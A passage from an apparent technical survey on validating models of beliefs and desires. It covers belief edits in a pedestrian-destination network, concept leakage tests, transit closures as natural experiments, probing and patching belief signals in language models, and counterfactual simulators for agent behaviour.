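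Some of the errors are unavoidable with so few recent walks. Suppose a pedestrian who thinks a café is open goes there on one walk in ten. The chance that this pedestrian skips the café on all five recent walks is 59%. Five walks without a visit would therefore raise the probability that a pedestrian thinks the café is closed from 14% to only 22%.

The choice of training patterns adds a problem that more walks would not solve. In the main simulation, nobody in the training data believes that any of the four homes, or any of five other places, is closed, so the network had no examples of how such a belief affects a pedestrian's destination. The edit also creates an unfamiliar pattern, with one place closed and the rest of its category open. In training, every category with any closed places had at least two. A developer who plans to edit individual beliefs should include training patterns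 with one closed place and vary which place it is.

Another check is to give each pedestrian somebody else's estimated beliefs. When Doering and colleagues did this halfway through the walk, the predictions barely changed, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.002. That is about the same as changing the probability of one of two equally likely outcomes from 50% to 53%. Marking every place as open changed the predictions more, by 0.024, which is comparable to a change from 50% to 61%. The network therefore responds somewhat to the general level of the belief values, but very little to which pedestrian holds which beliefs. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed this, because those on the belief inputs are overall about two thirds as large as those on the preferences.

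### Information leaking through the bottleneck

A labelled variable can also carry information that its label does not cover. Researchers call this leakage too, although it doesn't involve the test answers.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. One network estimated the probabilities that a digit was a four or a five, but the data contained no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. Both correct labels were always "no", so a network given those labels could only have guessed, with 50% accuracy. The second network was right 69% of the time because the probabilities varied slightly with the shape of the digit.

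Similarly, a belief value of 0.61 instead of 0.58 might help to identify a pedestrian, even though both mean "probably open". Setting the value to 0 would then remove this clue as well as change the belief, and the developer could not tell which change had affected the prediction. Doering and colleagues' training method can encourage this kind of leakage, because errors in the predicted destination also adjust the part of the network that estimates beliefs. During training, F1 for closed beliefs fell from 40% to 33% while the network's destination predictions improved. Leakage could produce this pattern, but so could training that came to favour destination prediction over belief estimation.

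*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a network that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten kinds of image. For the pedestrians, the developer would shuffle the preferences and beliefs among the training walks. Because the network also sees the current walk, its accuracy should fall to about 28%, the same as the walk-only program's, and a higher accuracy would suggest leakage.

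A second test needs no retraining. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well simple classifiers predict the answer from the learned concepts and from the true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If a pedestrian's estimated beliefs predict the destination better than their true beliefs do, the estimates must contain information besides those beliefs.

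Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful, because developers can rarely label everything that matters for a prediction. On this view, the extra information does no harm if the developer can edit a concept without destroying it, and if the rest of the network still responds to the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by adding a term to the training objective:

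extra loss = error in the final prediction when every concept has its true value.

One test used photographs of birds with only 22 labelled concepts. A network with 500 additional unlabelled variables normally responded badly to edits. The extra term made it responsive, and it identified the species 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a network designed to avoid leakage.

For the pedestrians, this method would train the network's last part on their actual beliefs as well as on the network's own poor estimates. In the examples with actual beliefs, no pedestrian ever goes to a place marked as closed. Training on them might correct the response to edits, but would not by itself improve the belief estimates. The developer would still need to test the edits on belief patterns kept out of training, because the network would have been trained on the others.

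### Comparing the edit with a re-run simulation

An edit that changes the predicted destination shows that the variable affects the model's output, but not that a pedestrian with that belief or desire would go where the model predicts. Doering and colleagues tested this by giving the simulated pedestrian the same edited mental state halfway through the walk and letting the simulator choose a new destination. The table shows how often the edited network's prediction matched the simulator's choice, first for the original pedestrians and then for new ones. "Many false beliefs" refers to the simulation with up to twelve closed places.

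| Simulation and edit | First choice matches (%) | First five include the destination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Few false beliefs, belief edited | 8.9 / 8.2 | 37.2 / 35.1 |
| Few false beliefs, desire edited | 9.0 / 9.5 | 33.4 / 36.0 |
| Many false beliefs, belief edited | 6.4 / 7.7 | 34.7 / 36.8 |
| Many false beliefs, desire edited | 18.1 / 21.5 | 43.3 / 47.2 |

Picking places at random would match about 4% of the time with one choice and 21% with five. Even a perfect model would not always match, because the simulator draws the new destination at random. If three food places remain and the pedestrian likes them equally, the best possible first choice is right only a third of the time.

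The researchers also found that every first-five result was significantly better than with shuffled destinations. This doesn't show that the edit helped, because a network may already list several food places for a pedestrian who seems to want food, and the new destination will often be one of them. A better baseline is the same network's list before the edit. The choice of baseline matters most for belief edits in the simulation with few false beliefs, where the first five included the new destination more than a third of the time. In that test, which was not limited to favourite places, marking the original destination as closed raised its probability by 0.001 to 0.002.

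Another of their measures would look favourable even if the edit did nothing. It takes the probability of the network's first choice after the edit and subtracts the original destination's probability before the edit. The first choice is by definition the most probable place, so with no edit the difference would be positive whenever the first choice was not the original destination, and zero otherwise.

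In a separate test, the simulator generated a complete new walk from the original starting point after the change in mental state. The unedited network received the first half of this walk and ranked the new destination first in 10% to 18% of cases and in its top five in 46% to 59%. This tests whether the network can recognise the new goal from new behaviour, so a good score would not validate the edit.

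### Edits on data from real people

A developer can't choose what a real person believes, but can ask what they believed. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys of people who lived through wildfires in the United States. The model infers six beliefs, such as "my home would be damaged" and "I might become injured", and uses them to predict whether someone will prepare, act at once, look for information or do nothing. It learns from the residents' actions alone, and the researchers use the reported beliefs only to check it.

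Chen and colleagues reversed beliefs to which the model assigned a very high or very low probability, setting those above 0.8 to 0 and those below 0.2 to 1. This changed 65% of the predicted actions. Reversing beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 changed only 16%. They conclude that confident beliefs strongly influence the model's predictions, but the edits to those beliefs were also larger, at least 0.8 compared with at most 0.6 for the uncertain ones.

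The percentages also include any change, whatever its direction. A resident who becomes convinced that the house will burn should be more likely to act, but a model that predicted the opposite would count equally toward the 65%. The meaning of a belief variable can reverse during training. Chen and colleagues normally prevent this by tying each variable to a language model's representations of "yes" and "no". When they removed the tie, all six variables became negatively correlated with the residents' reports. Accuracy on the four actions still rose from 84% to 87%, but accuracy on whether people finally evacuated fell from 92% to 86%.

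With the tie in place, all six correlations were positive but modest, between 0.18 and 0.41. The reports come from surveys after the fires, so they may also reflect what people did or what later happened to their homes. The reports can still reveal a complete reversal.

### Announced closures as natural experiments

When recorded movement data has no such surveys, Doering and colleagues suggest using natural experiments. If people change their routes only after a transport company announces a disruption, the change is evidence of what they believe is available. The developer can edit the corresponding belief in the model and compare the predicted change in routes with the real one.

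A closure in Amsterdam shows what data this would need. Yap and Cats (2022), in *Analysis and Prediction of Ridership Impacts during Planned Public Transport Disruptions*, used travel-card records to compare journeys before and during planned work on the network. Passenger numbers also change with the weather and school holidays, so their baseline was lines with similar demand that the closure did not affect. They excluded lines that shared at least two stops with a closed one, because diverted passengers might use them.

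Suppose a closure reduces trips on the affected routes from 1,000 to 600 a day, while trips on comparable lines fall from 5,000 to 4,500. Without the closure, the affected routes would probably have had 900 trips a day, so the closure reduced them by a third. A developer could take the records from before the closure, change "believes the line is running" to "believes it is closed", and check whether predicted trips also fall by about a third.

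Yap and Cats found that frequent passengers and weekday travellers reacted less than others, probably because many of them had to travel anyway. The edit should reproduce these differences too. A model that predicted the same fall for commuters and weekend visitors could match the total but still be wrong about how beliefs and desires interact.

However, a closure changes more than one belief. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems studied a strike on the London Underground that forced many commuters to try new routes. Some never went back to their old routes, apparently because they had found better ones. An edit that changes only "believes the line is running" should not reproduce this lasting effect. The developer could compare only the first days of a closure, or also edit what passengers believe about the alternatives.

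The line is also really closed, so even passengers who missed the announcement have to change their plans. A closure cancelled at the last minute would separate the belief from the fact, since the trains would be running. Anyone who stayed away because of the first announcement would be acting on a false belief, like the walker who read last night's sign.

Economists have long validated models of behaviour against changes of this kind. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden forecast how many people would use a new rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area and compared the forecast with actual use after the system opened. Such events are rare, so Keane and Wolpin (2005), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, held out a US state instead. They fitted several models of women's decisions about work, welfare, schooling and children to data from five other states,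 then tested them on Texas, where welfare benefits were much lower.

A statistical model with a separate adjustment for each state made the most accurate predictions for Texas, the held-out state. But when Keane and Wolpin gave the other five states Texas's lower benefits, this model predicted that many more women would claim welfare and far fewer would work. A model in which women plan ahead predicted less welfare use and slightly more work, as one would expect when benefits fall. The held-out test had favoured the model that responded wrongly to the edit, even though Texas was very different from the other states.

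An experiment gives a cleaner comparison. Wolpin and Todd (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, fitted a model of parents' decisions without using data from after the subsidies began, then compared its predictions with the effects measured in a randomised trial. A transport company could similarly send notice of a closure to a random half of its subscribers a day before telling the rest. Both groups would face the same closed line that day, so the difference in how many went to the station would measure the effect of the notice on what they believed.

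## Checking for beliefs inside language models

Doering and colleagues could edit a pedestrian's beliefs because they had built a labelled variable for each one. Developers train a language model mainly to predict text, and they don't label any part of it as a character's beliefs. When the model answers that a walker thinks the café is shut, the information behind the answer may be in one place, be spread across thousands of numbers, or never exist as a separate quantity. The developer therefore has to find a candidate belief variable before testing what it represents.

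Researchers can look for beliefs in many parts of a language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized model, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 in total. Outside researchers can inspect activations only in models with public weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models that are much weaker than the best current ones.

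### Probing and patching

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To look for a belief, the developer runs the model on many stories, records the output x of one head at the last token, and labels each story by whether the character believes the café is open. The training then finds weights w and a constant c that make

P(believes open) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c)))

fit the labels. If the probe is also accurate on new stories, the head's output contains enough information to work out the belief.

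The rest of the model may not use the information a probe finds. Activations contain information about much of the text, such as whether the words "did not see" occurred, and a probe can combine this information in a way that no later layer does. A probe can also memorise its training examples. Training a second probe on random labels reveals memorisation, because that probe should do no better than chance on new stories, but it doesn't show whether the model uses what the first probe found.

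Patching tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. The developer runs the model on two texts, copies an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the second run continue. If the answer changes as predicted, the copied activation carries information that affects the answer. Steering is a related method in which the developer adds a chosen direction to the activations instead of copying them from another run.

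*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows how much patching can reveal. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The right answer was coffee for one story and tea for a second, which had different drinks in a different order. When the researchers copied the last token's activations at a late layer of Llama-3-70B from the second story into the first, the answer changed from coffee to tea. When they instead copied the activations from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to beer, the other drink in the first story. The earlier activations therefore carried a reference to a drink's position in the story, which the model looked up afterwards. A probe for "tea" would not have distinguished this reference from the drink itself.

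### The first belief probes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B. They gave the model a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and labelled each statement for whether it was true and whether the main character believed it. Probes on many heads recovered whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than guessing at the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

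They then steered the most informative heads in the direction that the probe associated with the character's belief. This hardly changed the model's answers, although the probe had been accurate. They also tried a direction that separated statements the character falsely believed from all other statements. Steering in this direction raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, and its joint accuracy on the true-belief and false-belief versions from 31% to 58%. Random directions had almost no effect.

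The same steering method worked less well on a second model, DeepSeek-7B. It raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs, and joint accuracy rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering had mostly made the model more likely to treat characters as mistaken.

Later researchers extended the method, but their results were similarly hard to interpret. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes on the attention heads of a model that takes video input could accurately decode beliefs. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Activations that their probes associated with perceiving emotion also rose, and they conclude that emotional understanding mediates the improvement. To establish this, they would have to change the emotion-related activations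 alone. The improved score is also still below the 50% expected from guessing, because the questions come from BigToM and each has two options.

Changing a belief direction may also alter a model's answers about a person's beliefs with little effect on its predictions of what the person will do. *CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) used a game in which two agents hold gates open for a third to test four open models that accept images. Probes recovered whether an agent had seen the relevant event with 78% to 94% accuracy. Reversing the belief direction changed the models' answers about what one agent saw in 15% to 41% of scenarios, but their answers about what that agent should do in at most 6%. Belief edits in Doering and colleagues' network also had weak effects.

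The models' answers showed a poor understanding of the game, though. When an event happened out of an agent's sight, only 2% to 31% of their answers correctly said that the agent had missed it. They also nearly always recommended the same action for a given agent, so counting changed answers can miss shifts in probability that are too small to change the recommendation.

### Separating an outdated belief from its answer

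Comparing a true belief with a false one usually changes both whether the belief matches reality and which answer is right. Sahin and colleagues designed pairs of stories that separate these two changes. In one set of stories, Alice sees a food truck, the owner drives it to another street, and the model has to say where Alice would go to find it.

| What differs | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
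| Only whether the belief is outdated | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Truck moves from Juniper to Elm, Alice sees it (Elm) |
| Only the answer | Truck moves from Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (Juniper) | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) |
| Both | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it (Juniper) | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) |

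The right answers are in brackets. For each pair, the researchers copied one head's output at the last token from the first run into the second. If the head carries the property that differs between the stories, the second answer should change from Elm to Juniper in every row. The first row is the most informative because Elm is the right answer to both stories, so a head that carried only "Elm" could not produce the change. A head that carried "Alice's belief is outdated" could produce it by redirecting the model to where the truck stood at the beginning of the second story.

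They scored each head by

s = [L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] with the copied output − [L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] without it,

where L is the logit, the number that the model assigns to a possible next token before converting the numbers into probabilities. Raising the difference by one logit multiplies the odds of Juniper against Elm by about 2.7. The researchers repeated this for all 1,920 heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in both directions and with two further kinds of story, about dyed hair and a library book. Averaging the scores gave one profile of 1,920 numbers for each row of the table.

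Different heads mattered in the first two rows. Those that responded to an outdated belief were mainly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to the answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. The two profiles had a correlation of 0.21. Their sum had a correlation of 0.98 with the third row's profile, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for each alone. Gemma-2-27B showed the same pattern. The model seems to first detect whether the belief is outdated and then retrieve the matching location.

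### Outdated photographs and copied lists

The earlier heads might be specialised for beliefs. To test this, Sahin and colleagues built versions of the task that had the same structure but involved no beliefs. Deborah Zaitchik introduced one such control, which used photographs, for preschool children in 1990.

| Task | Outdated | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before the truck moves | Alice sees the truck move |
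| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before it moves | Someone photographs it after it moves |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1]` changes | `b = a`, then `a[1]` changes |

In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its contents when `a` changes, whereas `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes along with `a`. The model has to output the value of `b[1]`.

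Largely the same heads served all three tasks. The profiles for an outdated representation had a correlation of 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. (These figures count negative scores as zero, but the results hardly change without that step.)

Even if two tasks had similar profiles, the same heads could carry different signals for each. The researchers therefore took 22 of the heads and computed, for each task, the average difference between their outputs on outdated and up-to-date prompts. They scaled these differences to the size found for beliefs and added them to the heads' outputs on belief stories. They then measured how far this moved the preference towards the wrong location, compared with adding random directions of the same size.

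| Source of the direction | Shift on belief stories (logits) |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 23.2 |
| Beliefs | 20.9 |
| Code | 15.6 |

The direction from photographs worked at least as well as the one from beliefs, even though the belief direction came from the same stories it was tested on. Reversing the directions reversed the effect, and giving each head another head's direction produced shifts of less than one logit.

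Transfer was weaker the other way. On photograph stories, the belief direction had 68% of the effect of the photograph direction, and the code direction had 23%. On code, the belief and photograph directions had 36% and 39% of the effect of the code direction. The three tasks share a signal, but each also seems to have a task-specific one.

### What the variable stands for

The controls support labelling these heads as a signal that a representation of some kind differs from reality. A developer who had tested only belief stories could easily have chosen the narrower label "Alice has a false belief". The heads also don't seem to hold the content of the belief. In the code task, the similarities between their outputs correlated strongly with whether the list was a copy (0.85) and barely with what the answer was (0.06). To recover "Alice believes the truck is on Elm Avenue", the developer would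 have to combine the heads' signal with the location, which is stored elsewhere.

Even "departed from reality" may be a slightly wrong description of what the heads represent. In a further experiment, the researchers sometimes asked about an element that was the same in the copy and the original. The heads' outputs depended on whether the whole list was a copy, with no clear sign that they also depended on whether that element differed. The equivalent for Alice would be a signal that she is no longer observing the truck, whether or not it has moved. The evidence for this interpretation is weaker, since the outputs also varied with the element's position in the text. A story in which Alice leaves and the truck stays where it is would test the interpretation directly. If the heads respond as strongly as they do when the truck moves, they don't represent a false belief.

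These results don't rule out belief-specific computation elsewhere. Sahin and colleagues patched only the last token, and the model may already have worked out what Alice could see by that point. Prakash and colleagues found such an earlier stage in Llama-3-70B. Patching the sentence that says whether one character could observe the other changed the model's answer when done in layers 10 to 23. The photograph task involves no line of sight to work out. Some of the heads that Sahin and colleagues examined may also be specialised. In the belief task, 49 heads had a statistically significant effect, compared with only 19 in the photograph task, although the threshold for photographs was higher.

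Alice's desire never varies in these stories either. She always wants to find the truck, so the experiments can't show whether the model predicts an action by combining the signal with a desire, as the intended meaning of a belief requires.

### Routing over a shared slot

Steele, Wen and Han reached a similar conclusion in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026) by changing the question instead of the story. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They studied versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

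Steele and colleagues swap only part of an activation. They search for a few directions along which copying the values from another text changes the answer as intended, and they leave the rest of the activation unchanged. At the word for the colour, directions found for the belief question also controlled the reality question, with 87% to 95% of the effect they had on the belief question. The researchers call this part of the activation a value slot because it holds a colour but doesn't determine whether that colour is the one Anna believes or the real one.

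The separation appeared at the end of the question. The researchers copied a few directions there from a text about a different object in a third colour. The model had been answering with the real colour, but after the copying it always gave the colour that Anna believed the object to be. If the directions had carried a colour, the model would have answered with the third colour. Copying from a text about reality had the opposite effect. The two sets of directions, which Steele and colleagues call routers, were nearly unrelated, and using one in place of the other achieved at most 28% of the effect.

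A search of this kind may find directions that can force an answer but that the model doesn't normally use, so the researchers also removed the routers from ordinary runs. Without the belief router, OLMo-2's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions made almost no difference. One check failed on Qwen, where copying the belief router into a question that the model was already answering with the believed colour disrupted some answers when it should have changed nothing.

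The study also shows that probes can mislead. In one Qwen model, a probe at the colour word classified perfectly whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality, but the slot that controls the answer makes no such distinction there. A developer who relied on the probe would have concluded that the model separates belief from reality at that word.

These texts state Anna's belief, but a mental-state model usually has to infer it. So Steele and colleagues also wrote stories in which an observer sees one of two people paint the cup. Swapping which painter the observer saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, as it should. In Qwen2.5-14B, directions found for stated beliefs had 74% of their usual effect on inferred ones, so both kinds of belief largely use the same slot.

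The routers, like Sahin and colleagues' heads, are not specific to minds. In the companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han found that directions trained on one kind of context, such as "if things were different", also controlled the answers for paintings, beliefs and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the original kind of context, average transfer ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 across three models. The result applies only to stated beliefs, because these models, each with about 3 billion parameters, had failed to infer beliefs reliably from what an observer saw.

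Both groups found that the model stores a value early and selects it late, but the signals they found may differ. Sahin and colleagues varied whether the belief was outdated while keeping the question fixed, whereas Steele and colleagues used texts in which the belief was always false and, for each text, varied whose version they asked for. Nobody has tested whether the belief router works by activating the divergence heads.

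### Does a general mechanism count against understanding belief?

One argument for distinguishing beliefs from photographs is that a belief, unlike a photograph, can change when the person hears news and leads to different actions depending on what the person wants. A program that treats Alice's belief as a kind of photograph will be right in stories where she only misses an event, as in these experiments, but may go wrong when she hears about it later. Sahin and colleagues cite human brain-imaging studies in which one region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though researchers dispute how specialised that region is.

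The opposing argument is that understanding belief may partly mean applying a general idea to minds. People use the same arithmetic for money and apples, which doesn't show that they fail to understand money. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that language handles beliefs, pictures and hypotheticals with a single operation, and Steele and colleagues present their results as a mechanical version of that theory. On this view, a good belief system would reuse a part that detects outdated representations.

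For a developer, the second argument is stronger, because a variable can have its intended meaning and also have other uses. But it only shows that a general mechanism could be part of an adequate one. Developers can use the first argument to look for failures in cases where a belief and a photograph should behave differently.

### Controls to run

For each belief task, the developer should write a matching task about something non-mental, such as a photograph, with the same events, answers and order of mention. If an intervention works equally well on both tasks, its label should not mention belief. The developer should then add an event that affects only one of them. For example, if the owner phones Alice to say that the truck has moved, her belief is now up to date, but a photograph taken before the move is still outdated. The signal should change only in the belief task.

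Steering also needs a comparison with several random directions of equal size, because any large enough push can disturb an answer. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues found that single random directions changed the answer in anything from 2% to 57% of cases. Their own hand-made direction changed it in 48%, so comparing it with only one random direction could have made it look either impressive or worthless. A chosen direction that is no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 random ones.

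Stricter controls use directions that resemble real activations. When Sahin and colleagues pushed a later layer towards "outdated" on true-belief stories, accuracy fell from 93% to 64%. It fell to 86% with a random direction and to 78% with a direction computed after shuffling the true and false labels, so about half of the original fall did not depend on the right labels. The same push also lowered the probability of the right answer to simple location questions that involved no beliefs, from 0.90 to 0.63. On false-belief stories, the opposite push moved the preference by 13 logits but reduced accuracy by less than 3 points, compared with 2 to 5 points for the control directions. Developers should therefore report how many answers change, as well as the shift in logits.

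The final control is to find the heads or directions in one set of stories and test them in another. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) found that even neutral changes to a prompt can make probes worse at recovering beliefs. In all three of Sahin and colleagues' story templates, the outdated answer is mentioned first, so a signal for "first" would look the same as a signal for "outdated". They separated the two in code by matching the answer's position, and the heads still had an effect. A developer could separate them in stories too by choosing the heads on the food-truck and hair stories and testing them on library stories that mention the new location first.

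## Simulating behaviours that the developer chooses

Altering a story or editing a variable requires a recorded or written scene to start from. With a forward model, a developer can also generate behaviour that nobody has performed. The developer can then simulate how someone in a chosen mental state would behave and ask people what they see, make up a behaviour and check what interpretation or value the model assigns to it, or search for the behaviour that the model rates highest.

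### Staging a mental state for viewers

A walk generated from a chosen belief and desire often reveals little about them. In the earlier example with the broken coffee machine, an observer who sees a walk to the bakery should give "wants coffee, believes the café is shut" a probability of only 0.12, even when it is the true explanation. Someone who heads for the café, reads the sign and turns away shows the same desire and belief much more clearly.

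In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) choose a mental state, then search for the animation from which an inverse-planning model would infer it most confidently. They designed the method for animators, but it also tests the model. If the model is wrong about what helping looks like, people will not see helping in the resulting animations.

The animations show a robot and a living cube of cheese in a kitchen. The cheese wants to reach a pink or a green tile, but only 60% of its attempts to move succeed. The robot can push the cheese, and may want to reach a tile itself. It also receives the cheese's reward multiplied by a number ρ, which is positive if the robot wants to help, negative if it wants to hinder and zero if it is indifferent. To depict helping, the program maximises

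Σ P(ρ > 0 | everything shown up to step t), summed over the steps of the animation.

The sum is higher for animations in which the robot looks helpful from the start. The program tries 500 random starting positions and extends each one by choosing the best-scoring moves at each step. It also sets whether each of the cheese's attempts succeeds.

Without further limits, it could produce scenes that viewers would find absurd, such as the cheese failing ten times in a row, so the researchers penalised success rates far from 60%. They also added the hypothesis that a character is moving at random, and favoured animations that make this hypothesis unlikely.

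For comparison, the researchers made animations by ordinary planning, giving the robot an attitude and letting both characters follow their best plans. Each method produced 20 animations of each attitude. Each of 98 people watched a selection and said whether the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or whether the animation was unclear.

| Intended attitude | Viewers who saw it, searched animations (%) | Viewers who saw it, ordinary planning (%) |
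|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73 | 6 |
| Hindering | 62 | 29 |
| Indifferent | 73 | 75 |

A helpful robot often has nothing to do because the cheese can reach its tile alone, so viewers can easily mistake the robot for an indifferent one. The search selected situations in which the cheese needed a push.

The 73% also raises doubts about the model's confidence. In the plotted example, the model was confident from the beginning that the robot was helping, yet on average about a quarter of viewers gave another answer for the helping animations. Either the model is overconfident or some viewers were not paying attention. A developer could estimate how much inattention affected the results by including a few hand-made animations whose meaning is obvious.

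In another animation, the robot tries to help but has a false belief about which tile the cheese wants, so it keeps pushing the cheese off green and towards pink. The model has no variable for what the robot believes about the cheese. The researchers produced the effect by asking for a robot that would look helpful if the cheese wanted pink and hostile if it wanted green. They did not test whether viewers thought the robot was mistaken.

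People can also make the same mistakes as the model. In a second experiment, a hopping character pulled a box up a hill, and Chandra and colleagues searched for movements that would make the model infer that a light box was heavy. They showed 35 people pairs of animations and asked which box was heavier. With ordinary movements, people picked the heavy box 97% of the time. But when the character used the movements found by the search, 96% judged the light box heavier than an equally light one, and 69% judged it heavier than a box that weighed five times as much.

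The model in these experiments was a hand-written inverse planner. Chandra and colleagues mention a neural network from 2022 that infers goals about 10,000 times faster than such a planner, with roughly 10% lower accuracy. They suspect that the network would handle surprising behaviour poorly, which is a good reason to run the search on a learned model. If an animation produces the intended inference in the network but not in viewers, the developer can see what the network gets wrong.

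### Rewinding a simulator

If the observed agent is itself a program, the developer can run it in another situation to see what it would have done, instead of asking viewers. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator in which every chance event depends on one starting number, the random seed, so it can replay an episode exactly. The developer rewinds to a chosen moment, changes one thing and lets the agent continue, then checks a mental-state model's prediction against what the agent did.

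In one maze, a pill lay at the left or right end of a T-shaped corridor. During one agent's training, the pill was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. This agent reached the pill in about 99% of ordinary episodes, so an observer would infer that it wanted the pill. When the researchers moved the pill without changing the floor, the agent reached it only about half the time, because it was following the floor. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position, still reached the pill more than 99% of the time.

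In another maze, an observer could wrongly attribute a lasting belief to an agent. A tile at the start indicates which end holds the reward, and the agent then walks down a wide corridor. Two agents nearly always chose the correct end, but one had no memory. It walked along the wall on the correct side, so its position stored the information. Déletang and colleagues pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway along. The agent with memory still reached the reward more than 99% of the time, while the agent without memory did so 11% of the time in one direction and less than 1% in the other. A model that attributed the belief "the reward is on the left" to both agents would have predicted them equally well until the push.

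A developer cannot replay a real person's choice under different conditions, but can train agents with chosen preferences and use them to estimate what an unknown agent would have done. Déletang and colleagues did this with two rooms that each contained a red and a green reward. The gate to one room opened at random, and an unknown agent took the red reward. To estimate what it would have done if the other gate had opened, they trained one agent to like red and one to like green, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either kind. After one observation, the probability that it liked red was 0.996, and the probability that it would have taken red in the other room was 0.992.

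Confidence in this answer depends on there being only two kinds of agent. An agent that takes whichever reward is closest to the gate is neither kind. The researchers point out that such an answer can't be checked by observation and means little without a suitable group of similar agents.

A learned simulator may fill part of the gap. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train programs that take an observed episode and predict what would have happened if different actions had been taken under the same chance events. They found these programs easier to learn than ordinary world models when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of the actions. On a busy street, for example, it may be easier to work out how the scene would differ if a walker had turned back than to predict all the traffic from scratch. But the simulator predicts only the consequences of turning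 back, so a mental-state model is still needed to predict whether the walker would have done it.

People also keep chance events fixed when they think about what someone else might have done. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about social agents*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg showed 150 people a player who had ten steps to reach a star by a red or a blue path. Doors on the paths opened and closed at random. One group judged beforehand whether the player would win on a given path. Another watched the whole episode, including the doors on the path not taken, and judged whether the player would have won on that path. A third judged whether the player had won or lost because of the path taken.

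A simulation that replayed the doors' actual movements correlated at 0.94 with the second group's average judgments. The third group's judgments of cause correlated at 0.96 with the second group's, but only at 0.21 with judgments made beforehand. A rule based on the outcome and the doors' final positions did nearly as well, at 0.90, but it couldn't distinguish a door that opened in time from one that opened too late.

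For a developer, this means reusing the original random numbers after making a change. When Doering and colleagues edited a simulated pedestrian's mental state, their simulator drew a new goal. With the original numbers, a pedestrian who had gone out for food would still be looking for food after learning that their favourite place was closed, so the developer would be comparing two versions of the same walk.

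### Asking people to label invented behaviour

A variable that represents what someone wants should also value outcomes correctly, including ones that have never occurred. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, check this before any agent acts on the variable. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a generative model on recorded movement, so that it can estimate how likely any sequence of movements is.
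2. Use it to invent new sequences.
3. Have the person label each moment as good, neutral or unsafe, retrain the reward model on the labels, and return to step 2.
4. Once the person is satisfied, let an agent plan with the learned rewards.

The method invents four kinds of sequence. Highly rated ones can expose behaviour that the reward model overvalues. Poorly rated ones supply examples of danger, which recordings rarely contain. Uncertain ones are those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and novel ones differ from everything labelled so far. Each search maximises

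J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well the sequence τ fits the kind wanted, p(τ) is its probability under the generative model, and λ sets how much realism counts.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a small map and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it during testing. The first highly rated sequences ended in an empty corner beyond the goal, because the reward model, trained on a few demonstrations, always rated going further in the same direction as better. Labelling that corner as neutral corrected the mistake. The final agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models had learned only from real episodes fell into it 75% of the time and never reached the goal.

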